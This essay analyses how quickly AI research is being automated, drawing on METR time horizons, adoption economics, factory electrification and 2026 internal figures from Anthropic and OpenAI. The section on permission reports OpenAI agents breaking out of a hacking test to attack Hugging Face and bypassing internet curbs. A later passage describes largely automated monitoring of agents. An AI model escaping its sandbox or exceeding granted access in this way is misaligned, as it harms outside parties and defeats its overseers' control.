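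This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it rests on the uncertain assumptions that later models have the same slope, the horizon keeps doubling every four months, and the task is typical for its length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's later figures, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Some readers of the data also think the slope has been changing from model to model, although the trend is noisy.

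The same calculation works for other slopes. Mertens and colleagues estimated the slope in METR's data, pooling all the models, and found that it was four times as steep as in their own study. The first row of the table below shows the pure chain-of-steps theory, in which the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute of the task.

| Source of the curve | Log-odds lost per doubling of task length | Doublings needed to go from 20% to 80% | Assumed doubling time | Time needed |
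|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of error per minute | varies | 2.8 | 4 months | 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original tasks | 0.41 | 6.8 | 4 months | 27 months |
| METR's data, all models pooled | 0.33 | 8.5 | 4 months | 34 months |
| MIT FutureTech's study | 0.08 | 34 | 2.7 months | 7.7 years |

The two studies do differ, but METR's curve is fairly gentle. It is much flatter than it would be if each step of a task carried the same risk of failure. Even on METR's tasks, AI takes over two years to go from mostly failing at a typical piece of work to mostly succeeding, so workers and managers who were watching would have some warning.

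Mertens and colleagues think the gap is more likely to come from differences in the kinds of task than from very short tasks or rating errors. METR's tasks often have one right outcome, such as finding a subtle bug, while much office work can turn out acceptably in many ways. METR's set also includes tasks that take only seconds, but removing the shortest ones hardly flattened its curve. Errors in their own raters' estimates of task length could flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

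AI research contains both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some direct evidence by estimating how often AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling task length lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.7 in March and 0.5 in October, a drop at least as steep as on METR's curve and far steeper than on MIT's. If the log-odds kept rising at their March-to-October pace, the success rate on a task would go from 20% to 80% in roughly 15 to 19 months.

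That calculation uses only two groups of tasks from one company, and the longer tasks may differ from the shorter ones in ways other than length. Still, it suggests that AI research is closer to the wave end of the range than the average office task is.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. He also argues that the length of task it can complete with 80% success has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on that chart predicted. This is compatible with the rapid gains above, because OpenAI's curve became flatter between March and October. A flatter curve means that models improve faster on tasks they usually fail than on tasks they already do fairly well. Companies that need reliable work will therefore notice less progress than the 50% horizon suggests.

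### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, but accuracy rose sharply once the models passed a certain size.

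Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten digits of an answer are correct. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, this rises to 35%, and at 99% it rises to 90%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

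Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, and the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Scores that give partial credit are better for predicting what the next model will do. But an all-or-nothing score may be right for someone who needs the answer, because an experiment with nine sound steps and one fatal mistake is often worthless. A model's usefulness can therefore rise sharply even when its underlying skill improves gradually.

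Later work suggests that some of the jumps are real, but that even a real jump can be predicted to some extent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On several tests, models performed no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality and then began to improve, even under smooth scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that an ability appeared earlier when small models were trained further on the relevant task. This made it possible to predict roughly when larger models would gain the ability without such training.

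### A fast rise on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent case of a steep rise is in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzles to compare AI with people. The model plays small, unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

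If we treat these scores as success rates, a model improving at the pace seen between July and September would go from 20% to 80% in about three months, compared with 27 months in the illustration from METR's data. Anyone who saw only the March and September results would describe the progress as a crashing wave.

The designers of such tests look for tasks that people find easy and current models can't do, which makes a sharp rise more likely than it would be for a random task. AI Impacts' collection has a similar bias, because AI Impacts searched for suspected jumps. AI companies also have a reason to work on a weakness once a famous test has exposed it. The test had only six months of history, so there was no long trend to use in calculating the size of a discontinuity.

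GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and so allows a fair comparison with the earlier scores. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% in a set-up with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in context during a game. With those features, it could apparently handle most of the games it had failed in the standard set-up.

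### Adding up many tasks

Research consists of many tasks, so even if AI masters each one quickly, its overall ability may still grow smoothly. Success on a single task usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. The average over all tasks depends on when each of these curves rises:

average success at time t = the mean over all tasks of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − d)))

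Here, d is the date on which AI reaches 50% success on a task, and k sets how fast its success rate rises around that date. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and AI takes one year to go from 20% to 80% on each (so k is 2.77 per year). The table below shows the average success rate in three cases. In the first, the dates are spread evenly over ten years. In the second, AI reaches 50% on every task in year 5. The third is like the first, except that 60 of the tasks, of all difficulties, also require one skill that AI lacks until year 5.

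| Time | Dates spread over ten years | Same date for every task | 60 tasks share a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 30% | 0% | 12% |
| Year 4 | 40% | 6% | 16% |
| Just before year 5 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Just after year 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Year 6 | 60% | 94% | 60% |
| Year 7 | 70% | 100% | 70% |

In the first case, the average rises by 10 points a year, and the average alone doesn't show how quickly individual tasks are changing. In the second, the whole field changes as fast as a single task. In the third, the average rises slowly, jumps by 30 points, and then rises normally again. The jump equals the backlog of work that AI could already have done if it had not lacked that one skill. This backlog grows until AI gains the skill.

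METR's results show signs of the first case. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve for tasks of a given length therefore averages tasks that are very easy for AI with tasks that are very hard for it. A particular task can go from very hard to very easy between two models, far faster than in the 27-month illustration, while the average changes slowly. The MIT tasks may be even more varied, which could be another reason for their flat curve.

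The ARC-AGI-3 results look more like the third case, since one change in the surrounding software made a large group of games solvable at once. In research, the skill most likely to be missing is judgement, for example about which question is worth studying or whether a result means anything. Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that a program can check. This method is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

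METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

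If judgement is a single skill that many research tasks share, AI could become able to do many of those tasks at once when it acquires that skill. But "judgement" may be a loose name for many separate skills, in which case AI will probably acquire them one at a time and the number of tasks it can do will rise more smoothly. The test-design result can't settle this because it is an all-or-nothing score of zero, and the dispute over emergent abilities showed that such a score gives little idea of how close a model is to succeeding.

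## Why work that could be automated often is not, at first

People may keep doing a research task long after a machine could do it. An organisation must first find that the machine is cheaper than the person, set up a way to catch its mistakes, reorganise the work around it and give it permission to act. Delays in any of these steps keep the share of research that is automated below the share AI could do, and partly determine whether a sudden gain in ability leads to a sudden rise in automation.

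### Cost against wages

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how much of the work AI could do would be worth automating. They chose computer vision (AI that interprets images) because its costs were fairly well understood, and found 420 tasks in O*NET that computer vision might do. People who knew each job said how accurate a system would have to be to replace staff. The researchers then compared the cost of building and running such a system for five years with the cost of the staff it would replace. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved money on tasks that made up only 23% of the pay for vision tasks.

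Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year. Five years of those savings are worth about $65,000 today at the study's 5% discount rate, and they judge that a system would not be worth its cost. A supplier that sold the same system to a hundred such bakeries could spread the development cost across all of them, and their combined savings would be worth about $6.5 million.

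*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, considered firms that could automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. It found that work accounting for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating for single firms, and that most of the saving came from partial automation. This is because the last gains in accuracy are expensive. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 300 times as many training examples. A firm may therefore do best to accept moderate accuracy and keep people for the doubtful cases indefinitely. If all firms shared one system, the portion worth automating would rise sharply.

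Both estimates are for systems tuned to a particular task, so the percentages are a poor guide to language models, which firms can rent ready-made. For a lot of office and research work, the development cost that stops the bakery from automating has largely gone, but running costs remain. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that about 20% of respondents' organisations had limited their use of AI because of operating costs.

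Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the 2024 study, predicts that automation will come in two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, which could be disruptive. Automation then slows, because the remaining tasks need lower costs or new business models to be worth automating.

### Errors and checking

Suppose a researcher who costs $100 an hour needs four hours for a task. A machine's attempt costs $20, and she needs an hour to check it. If the attempt is wrong, she throws it away and does the task herself. Handing it over saves money when

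chance of success > (cost of attempt + cost of checking) ÷ cost of the person doing the task

Here the threshold is $120 ÷ $400, or 30%. If checking takes three hours, it rises to 80%. OpenAI's agents reached 46% on the company's own tasks of two to four hours, which would meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second.

The formula assumes that she catches every error. If she misses a mistake in 2% of the machine's results, and each one wastes $20,000 of experiments, the expected loss is $400 per task, the same as paying her to do it by hand. But she also makes mistakes when she does the task by hand, so the comparison should include only the losses from the machine's additional mistakes.

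Automation can take a long time when errors have serious consequences. Murray reports that in MIT FutureTech's study, the rate at which AI fails at office tasks halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, failures would take seven to nine years to fall from 10% to 1%, so the same line of models could take over a task that tolerates 10% failures most of a decade before one that tolerates only 1%.

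Thresholds like these can make gradual progress look sudden. A manager who follows the formula hands over none of the four-hour tasks when the success rate is 29% and all of them when it is 31%. The change is much smoother across a whole laboratory, because tasks vary widely in how long they take to check and so have different thresholds.

### Electric motors in American factories

Even a cheap and reliable machine may bring little benefit until people reorganise the work around it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used factory electrification to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little.

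Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machines within about two years. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors made up less than 0.5% of the power capacity in American factories at the end of the 1880s. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

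In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting (group drive). The savings often disappointed them, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor (unit drive). Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through them. But that meant building a new factory, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked.

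After about 1914, power from central stations became much cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped push industrial wages, relative to prices, 50 to 70% above their level of a decade earlier. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants. David and Wright report that manufacturing productivity, measured against both labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. This acceleration, which they call a "remarkable discontinuity", occurred in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

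Electricity's share of factory power rose steadily, by roughly 3 percentage points a year from 1904 to 1929, both before and during the surge in output. The pace of output jumped in the 1920s because factories changed how they used their motors.

Obstacles other than reluctance to rebuild also delayed electrification. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, highlights finance and infrastructure to explain why many manufacturers did not electrify despite large gains. David warns against treating the pace of electrification as a timetable for computers. But in both cases, the speed of a change depends on how hard it is to alter everything connected to it. A laboratory that pastes AI answers into its old routine of weekly meetings and manual sign-offs resembles a factory that used group drive.

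### How far firms have got with AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. The share using it in some part of their business rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% by early October. The share is much higher among firms with at least 250 employees, for which Willison (2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7% in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

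These figures all come from a question that the Census Bureau introduced in November 2025. Before then, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison's chart shows adoption under that earlier wording at between 7 and 13% in September 2025, depending on firm size. Joining the two series would show a large jump in adoption that came only from the change in the question.

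So far, firms have adopted AI about as fast as they planned. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that at the start of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June that share were using it. The following winter, 22% expected to be using it within six months, and about that many were.

Having AI is very different from handing work to it, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census survey, finds that 57% of the firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and found a much higher adoption rate, 69%, but nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports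 that, of the small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

McKinsey's survey from May and June 2026 comes closer to measuring the work that firms have handed over to AI, because it covers agents. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling up agents in at least one function, compared with 27% a year earlier. Smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was also unchanged, at 37%. Tinkoff and colleagues find that the few companies with large gains tend to have redesigned their workflows around AI, much as David would predict, although well-run companies may simply be better both at redesigning workflows and at achieving gains from AI.

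### Permission, and the pauses of 2026

An organisation may also be unable or unwilling to let a machine act. Murray notes that in a real office, the information a task requires may be incomplete, hard to connect to the AI system or subject to regulation.

AI companies can grant most of these permissions themselves, and in 2026 two of them cut some back. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

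Those measures mainly slowed the development of more capable models. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI went further. The Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would also pause "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, meaning any use in which they operate other software. An agent that can't run code or open files can do very little research, so the pause apparently took work away from models that were already doing it, though they were as capable as they had been the week before. OpenAI has not said how much of its research went back to people or to weaker models, but the episode shows that the automated share of research can fall because a company decides to restrict its models, even when it has strong commercial reasons to automate more.

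### Whether AI research is an exception

Many people who expect rapid change in AI research would accept most of this for bakeries and banks, but they argue that AI developers can automate faster. Developers are the first to use each new model and can fit it to their own tools. Their work is digital, so they have no old factory to replace, and a company that delays may fall behind its rivals. Coding offers some support for this argument. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude's share of the company's new code rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about 15 months, whereas electric motors took two decades to go from 5% to 50% of factory power.

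One forecaster estimates that AI research would be automated about a day after it becomes 99% automatable. A critic replied that a decade, give or take five years, is more realistic, because staff resist replacement and the law makes large redundancies slow. He gives the example of conveyancing, the legal work of transferring ownership of a house. He believes existing models could do nearly all of it, but solicitors have not replaced their staff.

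The decade seems far too long for AI companies. Employment law limits how fast a company can dismiss people, but the company can give their tasks to AI immediately and keep paying them. Conveyancers also carry legal liability and face no rival who will overtake them within months. A defender of the one-day estimate pointed out that AI would already be doing much of the research before it reached the 99% mark, so the last step would complete a transfer that had long been under way.

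A day is plausible only for that last step, and only under favourable conditions. If agents already have access to the code, the computers and the budget, replacing one model with a better one is a software update. But someone first has to find out whether the new model can be trusted with the remaining tasks, whose results are likely to be the slowest to check. Experiments also run on the same chips as the AI systems that would conduct them, so handing over more work leaves fewer chips for the experiments. These delays add weeks or months that an estimate based on competition alone would leave out.

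For most tasks at these companies, the delay between models being able to do the work and being used for it seems more likely to be months than a day or a decade. Coding took 15 months at Anthropic, but the models improved a great deal in that time, so the delay in using what they could already do was probably shorter. Other research tasks may well take longer, because coding is unusually easy to check.

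### When unused ability builds up

The length of the delay decides how much of a jump survives. Suppose a new model suddenly adds 30 percentage points to the share of research that AI could do well and cheaply, and organisations hand over a constant fraction of the unused part in each period:

points handed over by time t = 30 × (1 − e^(−t ÷ average delay))

| Average delay | After one month | After one year | After five years |
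|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Six months | 5 | 26 | 30 |
| Ten years | less than 1 | 3 | 12 |

When AI's ability jumps, the automated share of research jumps with it if the delay in adoption is a day, but rises gradually if the delay is ten years.

Slow adoption also creates a backlog of work that AI could do but doesn't yet. If the share of work AI could do rises steadily by 10 points a year, then after five years the backlog is about 5 points with a six-month delay and 39 points with a ten-year delay. The backlog shrinks gradually if each team overcomes its own obstacles at a different time. Automation can jump if a single obstacle holds back many tasks and someone removes it, for instance by cutting the price, changing a law or building an automatic checker that people trust. Vision work has a backlog of this kind. Li and colleagues found that a shared system would make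 far more of that work worth automating.

Hospitals and heavily regulated laboratories are therefore more likely than AI companies to see a sudden jump in automation from abilities that models already had, because they take longer to start using new models. At an AI company that uses each model within months, a large jump in the share of work that is automated would probably require a jump in ability. The main exception is a long ban on using models while they continue to improve. If training stops too, lifting the ban mostly restores the earlier share.

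## How much of the work inside AI companies is done by AI

AI companies put new models to work within months, so if AI does a large part of research anywhere, it should be there. Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed figures in 2026. AI does none of Anthropic's measured research work if we count only the tasks it does entirely alone, but more than 90% if we count lines of code. Most of the competing estimates of how far automation has gone fall between those two figures.

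### A task list for AI research

OpenAI sorts some of its figures by the task categories that Epoch AI published in June 2026, and Anthropic uses the automation levels that came with them. The US government's O*NET is too coarse for this purpose because it covers the whole American economy and lists only fifteen broad tasks for computer and information research scientists.

Epoch AI compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks from published research and brainstorming. The list's six categories roughly follow the course of a project: deciding what to work on, designing it, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analysing the results, and communicating them. The "run" category, for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of computers healthy, and keeping models available to users. The list is especially detailed on tasks that need "taste",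 such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. AI researchers whom David Owen interviewed for Epoch AI in 2024 had expected AI to take over coding and debugging first, and the list can be used to check this prediction because it separates coding from choosing experiments.

The table below gives Epoch AI's definition of each automation level, with a made-up example in which an engineer deals with training runs that keep crashing.

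| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | She reads the logs herself |
| 1: Marginal | AI is occasionally handy but doesn't change how the work is done | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2: Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that searches the logs, and she checks it |
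| 3: Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI tests each cause that she suggests |
| 4: Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks AI to stop the crashes, and it finds a fix for her to approve |
| 5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crashes and repairs the runs |

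The level 4 example resembles a real case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days.

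Epoch AI's researchers also rated how far current AI automates each task, but they call these ratings "quite subjective". An AI company can make better estimates because it has records of which work people did and which work AI did.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale.

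Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it. The most common level was therefore "collaborates" (level 3), at about 64% or more of the work, where Claude did large pieces of a task while a person directed it closely.

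The percentages depend on how much weight each kind of task receives. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. Weighting them by hours, or by how many of the 15,000 tasks fell into each, could give a very different figure from the same ratings. For example, there might be hundreds of tasks in fixing small bugs but only a few in choosing the design of the next model. The sample may also overrepresent work that leaves written traces, such as coding, compared with work that people do in conversation or in their heads.

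Sampling from July also includes work that exists only because AI made it practical. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's service. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. Such work raises AI's share of the company's total work without replacing anything people do. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" because it ignores how AI changes which work a company does.

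Autor found that new tasks usually go to people first, but Anthropic gave the work of monitoring its own agents straight to machines. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Each week, an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work for further automated review, and most companies would not have hired enough people to read that many. Only about 50 transcripts a week reached a person.

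### Can Claude grade its own work?

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's own models made the ratings and that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Levels 3 and 4 are especially easy to confuse because the difference depends on how closely someone directed the work. If the graders wrongly rated 15% of level 3 work as level 4 and made no mistakes in the other direction, the true share of work led by Claude in August would be about 15%, not 26%.

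However, an error of constant size can't explain the rise since February. If 40% of the work had been at level 3 in February, the same graders would have promoted 15% of that work to level 4, and Anthropic would have reported at least 6% at level 4. It reported under 1%. An error that grew between February and August is harder to rule out, because Claude may have written more of the August records itself and described its own part more fully. The best check would be for people to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside study of the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

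Even if every rating is right, the jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because the index counts tasks as they cross a line. Suppose that each piece of work has a precise automation level, such as 3.4, and that these levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. Then

share at or above level L = 1 − Φ((L − average level) ÷ 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The table shows what happens if the average rises steadily by 0.14 of a level a month.

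| Month in 2026 | Average level | Share at level 3 or above | Share at level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.84 | 37% | 1% |
| April | 3.12 | 59% | 4% |
| June | 3.40 | 79% | 12% |
| August | 3.68 | 91% | 26% |

This invented history matches both of Anthropic's August figures and comes close to its February one. The average level rises at a constant rate throughout, even though the share at level 4 rises sharply while growth in the share at level 3 is already slowing. The real history may have been different, and Epoch AI's levels aren't evenly spaced. But the published numbers are compatible with either steady progress or a leap in the summer, and only monthly figures for every level could show which happened. Even steady progress would be fast, at nearly a whole level in six months.

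Projecting the 26% into 2027 would be a mistake. If we take the February figure as 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-curve, in which the log-odds rise steadily, reaches 90% in about February 2027. Exponential growth at the earlier rate would pass 100% in November 2026, which is impossible. The S-curve is the most reasonable of the three, but it depends heavily on the starting value, which Anthropic gives only as "less than 1%". If the true figure was 0.1%, the S-curve reaches 90% by about December 2026. The remaining tasks may also be harder to hand over than those Claude already leads. None of these curves can be used to predict when Claude will do any of the work alone, because the share at level 5 is still zero.

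### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI reports how often agents succeed and how much its researchers use them, but not automation levels. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning AI that can do clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's published success rates are for shorter tasks. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. By October, agents completed 35% of such tasks without help. An AI classifier made these judgements too, and for the September figures OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably removed a good deal of open-ended research, where it is hard to tell whether an attempt has worked. The "intern"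 claim may well be true, but it depends heavily on the qualification "under human direction".

Success varies greatly with the kind of work. The table's figures all come from OpenAI's November update, some directly and others as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

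| Kind of work | Estimated success rate of agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers hand over half of the monitoring, a 79% success rate means that agents successfully do about 40% of all monitoring. The choice of tasks also changes over time, and OpenAI warns that this may explain some of the improvement since March. Researchers may have learnt which requests are likely to work, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. Or they may have begun to trust agents with harder work,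 which would hide some of the models' improvement.

The low figures for some kinds of software are surprising if coding was expected to be automated first. One possible reason is that code for running models has to fit into a large existing system and handle heavy use, while an agent that monitors a training run only has to detect problems.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours as one agent workday. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday by mid-August and 5.7 by November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes the 5.7 as a figure per researcher per calendar day. If that is right, there were about 8 agent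 workdays for each human workday, since people usually work five days out of seven.

Running time is a poor measure of how much work AI does. Adding up the hours would put AI's share at 76% in August and 85% at the 5.7 ratio, but an agent that spends six hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours and succeeds. A researcher who runs four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer quadruples the agent hours counted. This can inflate the total substantially, because by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least sixteen.

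The staff themselves value the agents much less than those ratios suggest. The Russian report describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep access to advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so agents raise output per person by a factor of about 1.7. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but these give some reason not to treat an agent workday as equal to a person's.

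People clearly no longer do some of the work they used to. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding the sessions. Fewer people now ask for help in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. AlphaFold, by contrast, produced an enormous number of predictions while experimenters carried on as before.

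AI does much less of the work of choosing what to research. OpenAI sorted the text that its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August. The company also asked researchers where the core ideas behind two of its models came from. As Infobae reports, those who worked on pre-training, the first main stage of training, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. The interviews suggest that AI has begun to contribute core ideas, which came entirely from people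 one model earlier, but people may forget where an idea came from, and a few interviews can't give a percentage.

Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, though on a smaller scale. It picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. These results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which the researchers had done badly. The improvement over time is more informative than the level, and suggests that models are gradually getting better at choosing the next step.

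### Who writes the code

The share of code that AI writes has a longer record than any other measure. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and in April 2025 that the figure was well over 30%. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% from early 2026. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the code added to the company's codebase was in the low single digits before February 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. By November it was over 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

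Google's reported share of AI-written code in late 2024 was far higher than Anthropic's, probably because the companies were counting different things. A tool that finishes lines an engineer has begun to type generates a lot of code, but few people would say the tool wrote it.

A rise in AI's share of code doesn't necessarily mean that people are writing less. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times as much as the typical engineer merged in 2024. Claude's share could therefore have risen from almost nothing to 80% without engineers writing less code. Many probably do write less, and one Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about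 five months.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure how much that code is worth. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. The guess was about weaker models, and the trials discussed later are better evidence, but the reasoning still applies. If an engineer writes 100 useful lines and an agent adds 900 lines of experimental tools that she uses once, AI has written 90% of the code but contributed perhaps a tenth of the value.

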